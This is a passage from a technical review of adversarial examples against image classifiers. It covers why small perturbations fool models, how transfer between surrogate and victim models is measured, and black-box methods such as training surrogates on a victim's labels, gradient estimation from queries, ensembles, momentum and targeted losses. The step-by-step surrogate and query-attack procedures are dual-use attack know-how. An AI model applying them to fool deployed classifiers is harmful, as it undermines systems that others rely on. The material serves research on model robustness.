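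A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 2/255. The aligned perturbation moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. A perturbation with random signs typically moves it by about 0.03, which is smaller by a factor of √150,528 ≈ 388. A logistic regression turns the score into a probability, so a picture with a score of 5 has a 99.3% probability of belonging to the first class. The aligned perturbation can lower this to 0.1%, while a typical random one leaves it at 99.3%.

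The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of digits altered by the sign method, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise.

In 2014, many people blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, so a linear model was a useful test of that explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The input gradient of a linear model has the same direction everywhere, so the sign method is exact here, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. With ε = 0.25, the perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

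They argued that deep networks behave in much the same way because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. When they moved a handwritten 4 along the sign direction, the network's raw scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny, isolated regions. Kurakin and colleagues also found evidence against that idea when they printed adversarial photographs and photographed the prints with a phone. Many still fooled the network, although the attack did not account for the printer or the camera.

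### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument leaves out the original score, which is also a sum over n inputs and also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. A shift of 11.8 would outweigh a score of 5 but barely change a score of 500.

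To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make each misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, an average of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Having 51 times as many inputs therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage. The test slightly favours the objection, because pixels added by interpolation mostly repeat their neighbours, but it does show that the number of inputs alone cannot explain the effect.

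They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained linear classifier ignores the left half and gives all 5,000 pixels on the right about the same weight. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which would make a person hesitate too. The shift still grows with the number of inputs, but the distance to the boundary grows with it.

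One explanation is that the boundary between classes can tilt towards the data. Suppose a classifier has two inputs. In the training data, x₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ is always 0. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ then both separate the classes perfectly. To push the point (1, 0) across the first boundary, an attacker must lower x₁ by 1, but lowering both inputs by about 0.09 is enough to cross the second. Both classifiers are equally accurate on ordinary data, so nothing in that data prevents the tilt.

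Tanay and Griffin report that regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, limits the tilt. Measurements by Szegedy and colleagues on three linear MNIST classifiers are consistent with this. As the penalty increased, the average distortion needed to fool the classifiers on every training image rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14. Their error rate on new digits also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

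Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the 99% result has much to do with deep networks. Its budget of 0.25 is about 32 times the 2/255 of the worked example, and the changes are plainly visible. They look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs look like fine-grained noise. This criticism is fair, because the result shows that a model without hidden layers can be fooled but doesn't explain why deep networks are fooled by changes that nobody sees.

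Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the linearity of deep networks directly. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions and bends where two regions meet. Their algorithm finds every bend along a straight line between two inputs. They applied it to lines from test images to the same images perturbed by the sign method, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

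Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear regions. If the linear explanation were strictly true, the two images would lie in the same region. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the two data sets, the median attack line had 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length as a random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the excess was common but not universal. These bends would matter little if the slope hardly changed at them, but along the attack lines the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

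They conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false, and in its strict form it is. The success of repeated steps also suggests this, since one sign step would already be optimal if the loss were linear. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient.

A looser version of the claim has some support. Carlini and Wagner took 1,000 test images from each of two data sets and measured the target class's raw score along the straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The correlation between score and distance along the line was above 0.9. This measurement and the earlier one may both be right, because a gradient has an entry for every pixel, and most of those entries can change while the score along one line keeps rising. A high correlation also requires only a fairly steady rise, not a straight one.

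Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The finding makes more sense if the steepness of the score matters, because a function that is nearly flat around each image is both close to linear and hard to attack.

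The part of the linear explanation that holds up is that many small changes in the right directions add up, while random ones cancel. A single gradient usually gives directions good enough to move an input out of its correct class. Linearity makes those directions easy to find, but it does not determine how near the boundary is, and high dimension does not bring it nearer. The boundary could plausibly be close because it is tilted toward the data, although Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers.

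### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

White-box attacks on undefended networks had reached a 100% success rate by 2016, and there is little reason to think this has changed, since ordinary training still does not directly penalise a steep input gradient. In 2025, Guo and colleagues successfully attacked VGG-19 with an altered picture of a robin, but one picture and such an old network are weak evidence about newer models. The secrecy and query limits that Fenaux and colleagues cited in 2026 keep an attacker from obtaining the gradient but do not make the model more resistant to attack.

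## What transfer means and how often it occurs

A transfer attack succeeds only if an adversarial example made on the surrogate also fools the victim. Published estimates of how often this happens run from zero to over 95%. Differences in the models, the perturbation budget, and how researchers calculate the rate explain much of that range.

### Counting transfers

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) defines transfer as the number of inputs whose label from the victim changes when the attacker adds a perturbation made for the surrogate. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a collection of attacks for comparison, uses the same definition. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead counts every altered image that the victim labels wrongly. The counts differ when the victim mislabels unaltered inputs.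 If it labels a 4 as a 9 both before and after the change, only the second count includes that digit as a success. If the perturbation corrects the label to 4, only the first does.

A stricter definition starts from the set S of inputs that both models classify correctly and on which the attack fools the surrogate:

transfer rate = (number of inputs in S for which the victim misclassifies x + r) / (number of inputs in S)

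Suppose both models classify the same 900 of 1,000 images correctly. The attack fools the surrogate on 600 of these. It fools the victim on 180 of those 600 and on none of the other 300. The transfer rate is 180/600, or 30%. Dividing by all 900 gives 20%, which is the attacker's chance of success with an image chosen at random from the 900. The victim's total error rate, including the 100 images it got wrong from the start, is 280/1,000, or 28%.

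The first two figures are equal when the attack always fools the surrogate, but it doesn't always. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, a single sign step fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 49.2% of images and another image network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. So at least 5.4% of the images counted as successes against VGG-16 even though the attack had failed on the surrogate.

The same benchmark probably also counts some ordinary errors as successful attacks. Twelve attacks whose success on VGG-16 ranges from 36.5% to 72.6% all score between 39.7% and 40.8% on one adversarially trained victim, most likely because that model misclassifies most of the images counted as successes even without an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only images that every model under comparison classifies correctly, though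 it keeps failed attempts on the surrogate in the denominator.

### Any error, the same error or the chosen class

When an untargeted perturbation makes the surrogate classify a 4 as a 9, the victim may also output 9, or it may output a different wrong answer, such as 7. Most tables count both as transfer. If both models output 9, the perturbation may be adding evidence for a 9 in both, but if their wrong answers differ, it may only have weakened the evidence for a 4.

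The rate at which a victim model repeats the surrogate's errors should be compared with how often two models make the same error without an attack. If the victim picked its wrong answers at random, it would match the surrogate in one error out of nine with ten digits, and in one out of 999 with 1,000 classes. Those rates are too low a baseline because real errors are less random, and models may confuse a 4 with a 9 without any attack. The best-known transfer tables, from 2013 and 2016, record only whether the victim was wrong, so they do not show how often the errors match.

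When a targeted attack succeeds on the surrogate, the surrogate outputs the target class, so the victim makes the same error only if it also outputs that class. This happens less often than the victim making any error at all. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that one common attack fooled some victims up to 87.9% of the time when any error counted, but reached the target class about 20% of the time at best.

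Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured the difference between causing any error and reaching a target class by making perturbations on ResNet-50 and testing them on three other undefended networks. With a budget of 16/255, the strongest of seven attacks, called OPS, caused errors on 71.9% of images but reached the target class on 11.7%. With a budget of 4/255, the rates were 14.3% and 0.3%. PGD, the white-box attack that repeats sign steps, caused errors on 6.2% of images at the larger budget and never reached the target class.

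Targeted rates can be higher than these. Wang, Ge and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, and allowed targeted attacks 300 steps. L2T, an attack that searches for useful image transformations as it runs, reached the target class on 41.5% to 93.6% of images across seven undefended victims, with an average of 77.6%. Simple attacks rarely achieve targeted transfer, but the best attacks now do so regularly when the budget is large.

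### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single r that fools a model on many different inputs. It is easy to confuse with transfer, in which the same altered input x + r fools a different model. A perturbation can have either property without the other. For example, it could fool ten networks on one photograph but fail on the next photograph, or work on most photographs but only against one network.

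Some perturbations, to a degree, both work across many images and transfer between models. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) gives results for an older method that computed one perturbation on AlexNet and VGG16 together. The perturbation fooled those networks on 52.34% and 58.45% of images. It fooled VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, on 45.78% of images, but fooled three less similar networks on only 19.72% to 24.22%. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports an average fooling rate of 70.1% on networks other than the one used to compute the perturbation, for a method that needs no training images.

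### The 2013 table

Szegedy and colleagues made the first close measurements of transfer between networks. For each of six MNIST classifiers, they computed small perturbations that fooled it on every training image, then tested the altered images on the other five. Three of the classifiers were linear and differed in how strongly training penalized large weights. Two were small networks, and the last used features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

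The rows of the table list the classifiers the perturbations were made for, with the average distortion per pixel in brackets, and the columns list the classifiers tested on them.

| Made for | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, medium penalty | Linear, strong penalty | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty (0.062) | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
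| Linear, medium penalty (0.1) | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong penalty (0.14) | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100-10 (0.058) | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200-10 (0.065) | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
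| Unaltered images | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

The perturbations made for the 100-100-10 network fooled it every time, but fooled the 200-200-10 network on only 6.6% of images. Random changes would not produce even this rate, since the Gaussian noise was about 1.7 times as large and caused no errors in either network.

The transfer rate also depends on the direction. Perturbations made for the 200-200-10 network fooled the 100-100-10 network 20.3% of the time, three times the rate in the other direction. The perturbations made for the 200-200-10 network were also slightly larger (0.065 compared with 0.058), and the table doesn't show whether this accounts for the difference.

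The last row gives error rates on unaltered images, which are needed to interpret the other entries. The strongly penalised linear classifier misclassifies 21.2% of unaltered images and 21.1% of those perturbed against the 100-100-10 network, so the perturbations did not measurably increase its error rate. Its 21.1% is therefore not evidence of more transfer than the 200-200-10 network's 6.6%.

Perturbations made for the strongly penalised classifier transferred best, at 34.4% to 76.2%, but they were also the largest. Every row of the table has a different average distortion, so the effect of size cannot be separated from the effect of the surrogate. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the autoencoder's perturbations were larger than those for the 200-200-10 network but fooled the 100-100-10 network less than half as often.

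### Why the smallest perturbations transfer poorly

A minimal perturbation stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary. Suppose that, in some direction, the surrogate's boundary is 0.058 from the input and the victim's is 0.07. A perturbation of just over 0.058 in that direction makes only the surrogate misclassify the input, while one of 0.1 makes both models misclassify it.

Searching for the smallest change makes this problem worse, because it picks the direction in which the surrogate's boundary is unusually close. That closeness is partly an accident of the surrogate's training, so a victim whose training turned out differently will usually have its boundary farther away in that direction.

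Szegedy and colleagues tested larger perturbations in an experiment on whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, then trained a 100-100-10 network and a 123-456-10 network on the first half and another 100-100-10 network on the second. They perturbed test images minimally, then enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1.

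| Made for, then tested on | Training half | Minimal, about 0.06 | Enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100-100-10, then 123-456-10 | Same | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456-10, then first 100-100-10 | Same | 6.25% | 96% |
| First 100-100-10, then second 100-100-10 | Different | 5.9% | 43% |
| Second 100-100-10, then first 100-100-10 | Different | 8.2% | 27% |
| 123-456-10, then second 100-100-10 | Different | 5.1% | 22% |
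| Second 100-100-10, then 123-456-10 | Different | 8.2% | 50% |

The networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images, so the minimal perturbations barely transferred in most pairings. Enlarging the perturbations raised the error rate in all six pairings. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused errors on only 2.6% to 2.8% of images, so the larger perturbations did not work merely by making the digits harder to read.

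Adversarial examples therefore transfer between networks that share no training images, but much less often than between networks trained on the same images. Sharing data seems to have mattered more than sharing an architecture. The enlarged perturbations transferred at 96% and 98% between different architectures trained on the same half of the data, and at 27% and 43% between identical architectures trained on different halves. The experiment used only three small networks, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

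### Transfer between different kinds of classifier

Papernot and colleagues extended the measurements to five techniques, also on MNIST: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single pixels, and nearest neighbours assigns an image the label of the most similar training images.

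In one experiment, researchers used each of five techniques to train five models on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Perturbations of 0.3 per pixel transferred between logistic regressions at rates above 94% and between neural networks at rates of 49% or more. The other three techniques showed less transfer. Even the lowest rate for networks is far above the 5.9% that Szegedy and colleagues found for minimal perturbations with separate training data. The two experiments used different networks, but the larger perturbations are probably the main reason, since 0.3 is about five times the average distortion in the earlier work.

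In the second experiment, they trained one model per technique on all 50,000 training digits and tested every pairing. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. The decision tree was the most vulnerable overall, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which model the examples were made for. The neural network was the least vulnerable, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models gave only partial protection and still misclassified up to 44.14% of altered digits.

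The rows of this matrix are not all comparable. Papernot and colleagues tuned most of the attacks to make changes of similar total size, averaging 11.5% by their measure, but they could not tune the attack on the decision tree, whose changes averaged 1.05%. The low transfer from the tree may therefore be due to these smaller changes.

Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively, of inputs altered using a surrogate model. The attack first used 800 queries to the victim to label the surrogate's training data, so these rates don't apply to an attacker who cannot query the victim.

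### What inflates the reported rates

Transfer rates on photographs depend heavily on how similar the two architectures are. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, repeated sign steps computed on ResNet-50, the surrogate, fooled it on 99.6% of images. The same perturbed images fooled three other convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, at rates of 17.7% to 36.5%. The rates were only 7.5% to 15.7% for four networks based on transformers, which relate patches of a picture to one another. A single sign step fooled each of these seven models more often, although it fooled the surrogate on fewer than half the images. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details specific to the surrogate, much as the search for a minimum does.

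An evaluation that tests only convolutional networks would miss most of this drop. Averages can also hide it if they include the surrogate itself. The benchmark's average for repeated sign steps is 27.7% with the surrogate and 21.7% without it. For a basic attack computed on four surrogates together, the average falls from 66.8% to 52.2%. The proportional change can be much larger, as with a targeted attack called SU, whose average falls from 10.8% to 3.4%.

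Training data and class lists shared by the surrogate and the victim are harder to notice. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) list 18 earlier attacks. All had been tested on victims with the same classes as the surrogate, and nearly all on victims with the same training data. A real attacker may have neither the victim's class list nor its training data. To measure the effect, they collected about two million images from Flickr, Google and similar services, and trained surrogates on subsets with 2, 14 or 25 classes. They used these surrogates to make universal perturbations, which they tested against standard ImageNet classifiers.

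The victims' accuracy dropped by 33.63% with three surrogates of two classes each, and by 53.89% with 25 classes each. When the surrogates were ImageNet classifiers with the same three architectures and all the victims' 1,000 classes, the drop was 57.80%. Sharing the victims' classes made a larger difference with two sets of four surrogates, increasing the drop from 57.13% to 67.50% for one set and from 58.11% to 71.93% for the other.

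Sharing data and classes therefore inflated the attack's effect by about 4 to 14 percentage points compared with the 25-class surrogates, but most of the effect remained without it. These figures are uncertain because the ImageNet surrogates had also learned many more classes. The strict test also didn't remove all shared knowledge, since 15 of the 25 classes were also ImageNet classes. Jalwana and colleagues ran the attacks on only six classes.

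The number of classes in the victim model also matters. In a reversed experiment, accuracy dropped by an average of 31.05% for two-class victims, 37.97% for 14-class victims and 49.91% for 25-class victims. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust. A simpler explanation may be that a two-class model has only one possible wrong answer, and random guessing would still be right about half the time.

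The choice of surrogate can change the transfer rate more than any of the factors above. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled undefended victims 6.2% of the time, while those made on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled them 78.5% of the time with the same budget of 16/255. In *RobustBlack* (2024), however, undefended surrogates beat defended ones by an average of 35.19 percentage points against an ordinary ResNet-50. A rate from a single surrogate is therefore a poor guide to what another attacker would achieve. The victim matters just as much. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), a set of five surrogates had a transfer rate of 63.5% to an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 9.5% to a defended one.

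Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that high untargeted transfer rates at 16/255 partly reflect damage to the picture, which would confuse any model. They note that the rate fell from 71.9% to 14.3% when they reduced the budget to 4/255. This is weak evidence, because a perturbation that exploits a weakness shared by both models also has to be large enough to cross the victim's boundary, as the 2013 experiment showed. The size of the change also cannot be the whole cause, since PGD used the same large budget and rarely transferred. A better control would be to turn each perturbation upside down before adding it, as Elsayed and colleagues did in their tests on people.

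The same attack can give quite different results in two papers. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, OPS fooled the transformers ViT and Swin on 65.0% and 67.2% of images in tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, but on 90.6% and 96.3% in tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues. The papers used different selections of images and may have used different trained versions of the networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn about differences between versions, noting that newer published weights for ResNet models are more robust than the old ones.

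They also criticise tests on images that exist only as unrounded numbers. Saving a picture can round away changes of less than half a brightness level, and JPEG compression alters the picture further. They recommend saving every adversarial example as an ordinary image file before testing it.

Weak comparisons between attacks make progress look faster than it is. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compared more than 30 attacks under the same conditions. When Wang, Ge and colleagues later did the same for more than a hundred, several newer methods failed to beat an older one, VMI-FGSM. Its success rate averaged 52.7%, while two of its successors averaged 36.3% and 39.9%.

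*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that use several surrogates and then adjust the perturbation after a few queries to the victim. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including defended victims and less convenient combinations of surrogate and victim. The attacks performed worse in the harder settings, and the queries brought little or no benefit over methods that made none, although earlier papers had attributed much of the attacks' success to the queries.

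A model's owner does not know which surrogate an attacker will choose. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, consider it infeasible to test every surrogate. They suggest using at least one that represents inputs much as the owner's model does and at least one that does not, assuming that different surrogates expose different weaknesses. They offer no measurements showing that this catches more successful attacks than choosing surrogates at random.

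## How attackers raise transfer without seeing the model

An attacker who cannot see the victim model's parameters needs a surrogate with the same weaknesses. The attacker can submit inputs to the victim and train a surrogate on the labels it returns. The attacker can also download models that other people have trained for a similar task, which requires no contact with the victim.

### Training a surrogate on the victim's labels

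The difficulty with the first route lies in choosing what to submit. Nobody can submit every possible image, and when Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried random noise, the surrogate failed to learn. They therefore started from a few realistic images and used the surrogate to generate the rest:

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
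2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Submit the images to the victim and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
5. Make a new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set, and go back to step 3.

The new image in step 5 is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

where F_y(x) is the probability that the surrogate gives to the victim's label y, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The new images lie in directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the victim's labels for them help to locate the boundaries between classes. The set doubles in each round, and 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

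The first target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a company whose service trained classifiers automatically. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and received a network that was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels. Starting from 150 other MNIST digits, they trained a surrogate that reached 81.20% accuracy. They then altered 10,000 test digits with one step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. The paper reports that a start from 100 digits took 6,400 labelled images, which is six doublings. With the same number of doublings, the first surrogate would have needed 9,600.

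Papernot and colleagues also trained MNIST classifiers through Amazon's and Google's services and attacked them with the same budget. The table gives the victims' error rates for two kinds of surrogate. The runs with 2,000 queries used a refined method that sometimes reversed the sign of λ and, in later rounds, extended only a random sample of the images.

| Victim and surrogate | 800 queries | 2,000 queries, refined | 6,400 queries |
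|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, neural network | 87.44% | 95.68% | 96.78% |
| Amazon, logistic regression | 96.19% | 95.83% | 96.43% |
| Google, neural network | 84.50% | 91.57% | 97.17% |
| Google, logistic regression | 88.94% | 97.72% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which probably explains why a surrogate of that kind needed only 800 queries.

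The researchers did not know how the services had built the models, but they were attacking digit classifiers they had ordered through their own accounts, not products that the companies sold. The attack could change every pixel by almost a third of its range. The rates also include digits that the models would have misclassified without the attack, about 5% at MetaMind and 8% at the other two. The attacker also had little control over the resulting label. As the allowed change grew, MetaMind's network labelled most of the altered digits as 4 or 8.

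A surrogate doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. In another test by Papernot and colleagues, on 43 classes of German traffic signs, a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy produced examples that transferred as well as or better than those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy. Their figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the surrogate's architecture matters little. With a budget of 0.4, transfer to a local MNIST network ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across nine architectures, and the highest rate came from a copy of the victim's architecture. The other architectures came closer to that rate at larger budgets.

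In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a separate surrogate model for each image they attack. They submit the image and 299 similar ones to the victim model, train a small network on its answers, and attack that network. If the resulting example doesn't fool the victim, they add it to the training set with the victim's label, shrink the region they search, and repeat. With about 488 queries per image, the method fooled two ImageNet classifiers on all 100 test images, even when the classifiers returned only labels.

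The changes were large, however. The greatest change to any pixel value averaged 0.153 for one victim and 0.165 for the other. These are about 39 and 42 levels out of 255, roughly five times the common budget of 8. GeoDA, the best competing method by this measure, needed 0.180 and 0.190 with slightly more queries. Chistyakova and Pautov also prove that their method must succeed within a fixed number of rounds, but the proof assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round, however small the search region has become. This assumption is strong because the surrogate has just learned the victim's label for the failed example at the centre of that region.

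An attacker who can query the victim can also skip the surrogate and use the victim's outputs to adjust the perturbation. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimated the input gradient by adding random noise to an image, subtracting the same noise from the original, comparing the victim's scores for the two versions, and averaging over many noise patterns. They used this estimate for PGD steps. With a budget of 0.05, about 13 levels, they made Inception v3 output a randomly chosen target class for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the victim returned only its top label and that label's probability, they succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. With the label alone, they succeeded on 90% with a median of 2.7 million. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged at least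 $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so these medians would have cost about $22, $113 and $6,500. A query-based attack can reach a chosen class reliably, and the attacker knows when it has worked. But it sends the victim a long series of nearly identical images, which an operator may notice, whereas a transfer attack sends only the finished image. Adding a few queries to a transfer attack may not combine these advantages, since TransferBench found that they brought little benefit.

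### Attacking several public models at once

Without queries, the attacker cannot fit the surrogate to the victim and has to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate. A perturbation that fits one surrogate too closely does badly on other models, much as a model that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023; journal version 2026) compare 23 transfer attacks in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* and note that many attacks use the same remedies that help models generalise.

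The counterpart of collecting more training data is to attack an ensemble, meaning several surrogates together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, did this by minimising

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(x + r) ) + λ‖r‖

Here pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target class, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and λ now sets the penalty on the size of the perturbation. In practice, Liu and colleagues set λ to zero and controlled the perturbation's size through the step length.

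Suppose three surrogates have equal weights. A perturbation that raises the target's probability to 0.9 in one surrogate and leaves it at 0 in the others gives an average of 0.3 and a loss of 1.20. One that raises it to 0.6 in all three gives a loss of 0.51. The search therefore favours changes that work on every surrogate over those that exploit a quirk in one surrogate's boundary. The formula doesn't require every surrogate to be fooled, though, and in the experiments some were not.

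Liu and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and gave each photograph a target class far in meaning from its true one. They made perturbations on each network separately and tested them on the other four. They also made them on four networks together and tested them on the fifth. The table shows how often each victim gave any wrong label after an untargeted attack, and how often it gave the target class after a targeted one. The ranges cover the four possible single surrogates for each victim.

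| Victim | Any error, one surrogate | Any error, four surrogates | Target class, one surrogate | Target class, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The ensemble improved untargeted transfer with less distortion, a root-mean-square change of about 17 levels out of 255 compared with about 23 for single surrogates. Targeted attacks, which almost never worked with single surrogates, worked fairly often with the ensemble. The ensemble's targeted examples had a larger distortion of about 30 levels, but this cannot explain the improvement, because larger distortions did not help the single surrogates.

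The ResNet results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because whenever a ResNet was the victim, two closely related models were among the surrogates. The ensemble had no close relatives of VGG-16 or GoogLeNet, so their rates of 24% and 11% better indicate what an attacker could have expected against an unfamiliar architecture at the time. All of these distortions are also large. By comparison, a max-norm budget of 16/255, which is generous by later standards, limits distortion to 16 levels.

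### Why a chosen label rarely carried over

Liu and colleagues used repeated steps to make targeted examples on a single network. That network assigned the target class to all of them, but other networks did so for at most 4%. The rate on other networks never exceeded 10%, even when the researchers counted any example whose target was among the five most probable labels.

To see why, they changed a picture of an anemone fish in two directions, VGG-16's input gradient and a random direction, and mapped the labels each network gave. The region where each network gave the correct label was small and surrounded the original picture, and these regions nearly coincided. A step that left one network's region therefore usually left the others' too, which is all an untargeted attack requires.

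Beyond that region the networks agreed less. The three ResNets shared the first wrong label along the gradient, "orange", but farther out even they disagreed. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere on the map. An attack that follows a single gradient moves along only one line across such a map, so it usually won't reach the target class, however far it goes.

Attacks with many steps can change direction and find the target region in the surrogate, but that region may lie elsewhere in the victim. Liu and colleagues drew a second map, using the direction of a targeted perturbation made on four surrogates, which were all their networks except ResNet-101. The surrogates' target regions overlapped well, and ResNet-101 had a much smaller target region with almost the same centre. Searching for a point that all the surrogates assign to the target class seems to have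 moved the perturbation towards the middle of the region, where an unseen model is more likely to assign that class too. These maps show one photograph and two directions out of about 150,000, so they illustrate the explanation but do not establish it.

### Momentum, resizing and losses for a target class

An attacker with only one surrogate can vary other parts of the computation. Momentum changes how the attack uses gradients. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient at the current image and forgets the earlier ones. With momentum, the attack keeps a running total,

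gₖ = μ · gₖ₋₁ + ∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)

and takes its step along the sign of gₖ, where μ sets how much of the old total remains. Suppose that μ = 1 and that the gradient for one pixel is 0.4, then 0.3, then −0.2. PGD reverses direction at the third step. The running total is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, so the attack with momentum keeps going. A brief reversal often comes from a small irregularity in the surrogate's loss, and a direction that persists over several steps is more likely to work on other models.

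Random resizing changes the input at every step of the attack. The program shrinks or enlarges the picture by a random amount, pads it to the required size, and computes the gradient on the result. A pattern that fools the surrogate only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters stops working when the picture shifts by a few pixels. The perturbation therefore builds up from patterns that still work after the shift, which depend less on how one network processes one arrangement of pixels. Averaging the gradient over several resized copies at each step strengthens the effect but takes more computation.

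Targeted attacks also benefit from a different loss. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the target class, and its slope with respect to the target's raw score is −(1 − p). The slope has size 0.5 at p = 0.5, but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the attack adds up gradients from successive steps without rescaling them, the later ones hardly count, and the perturbation stops improving once the surrogate gives the target class a high probability, though the victim may need a perturbation that favours that class much more strongly. The logit loss, one of several that Zhao and colleagues list for targeted attacks, raises the target's raw score directly, so the size of its slope stays at 1. The triplet loss favours perturbations that move the output towards the target class and away from the original one. Some attacks instead try to match the outputs of the network's middle layers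 to those for a real image of the target class, because the middle layers respond to features that many networks have in common, while the last layers are more specific to one model.

Momentum alone does little to help targeted attacks transfer. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, attacks using only momentum reached the target class less than 3% of the time, and a variant that added a one-step look-ahead reached it 9.4% of the time. An attacker with several models can combine these techniques with an ensemble.

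### An early method against its successors

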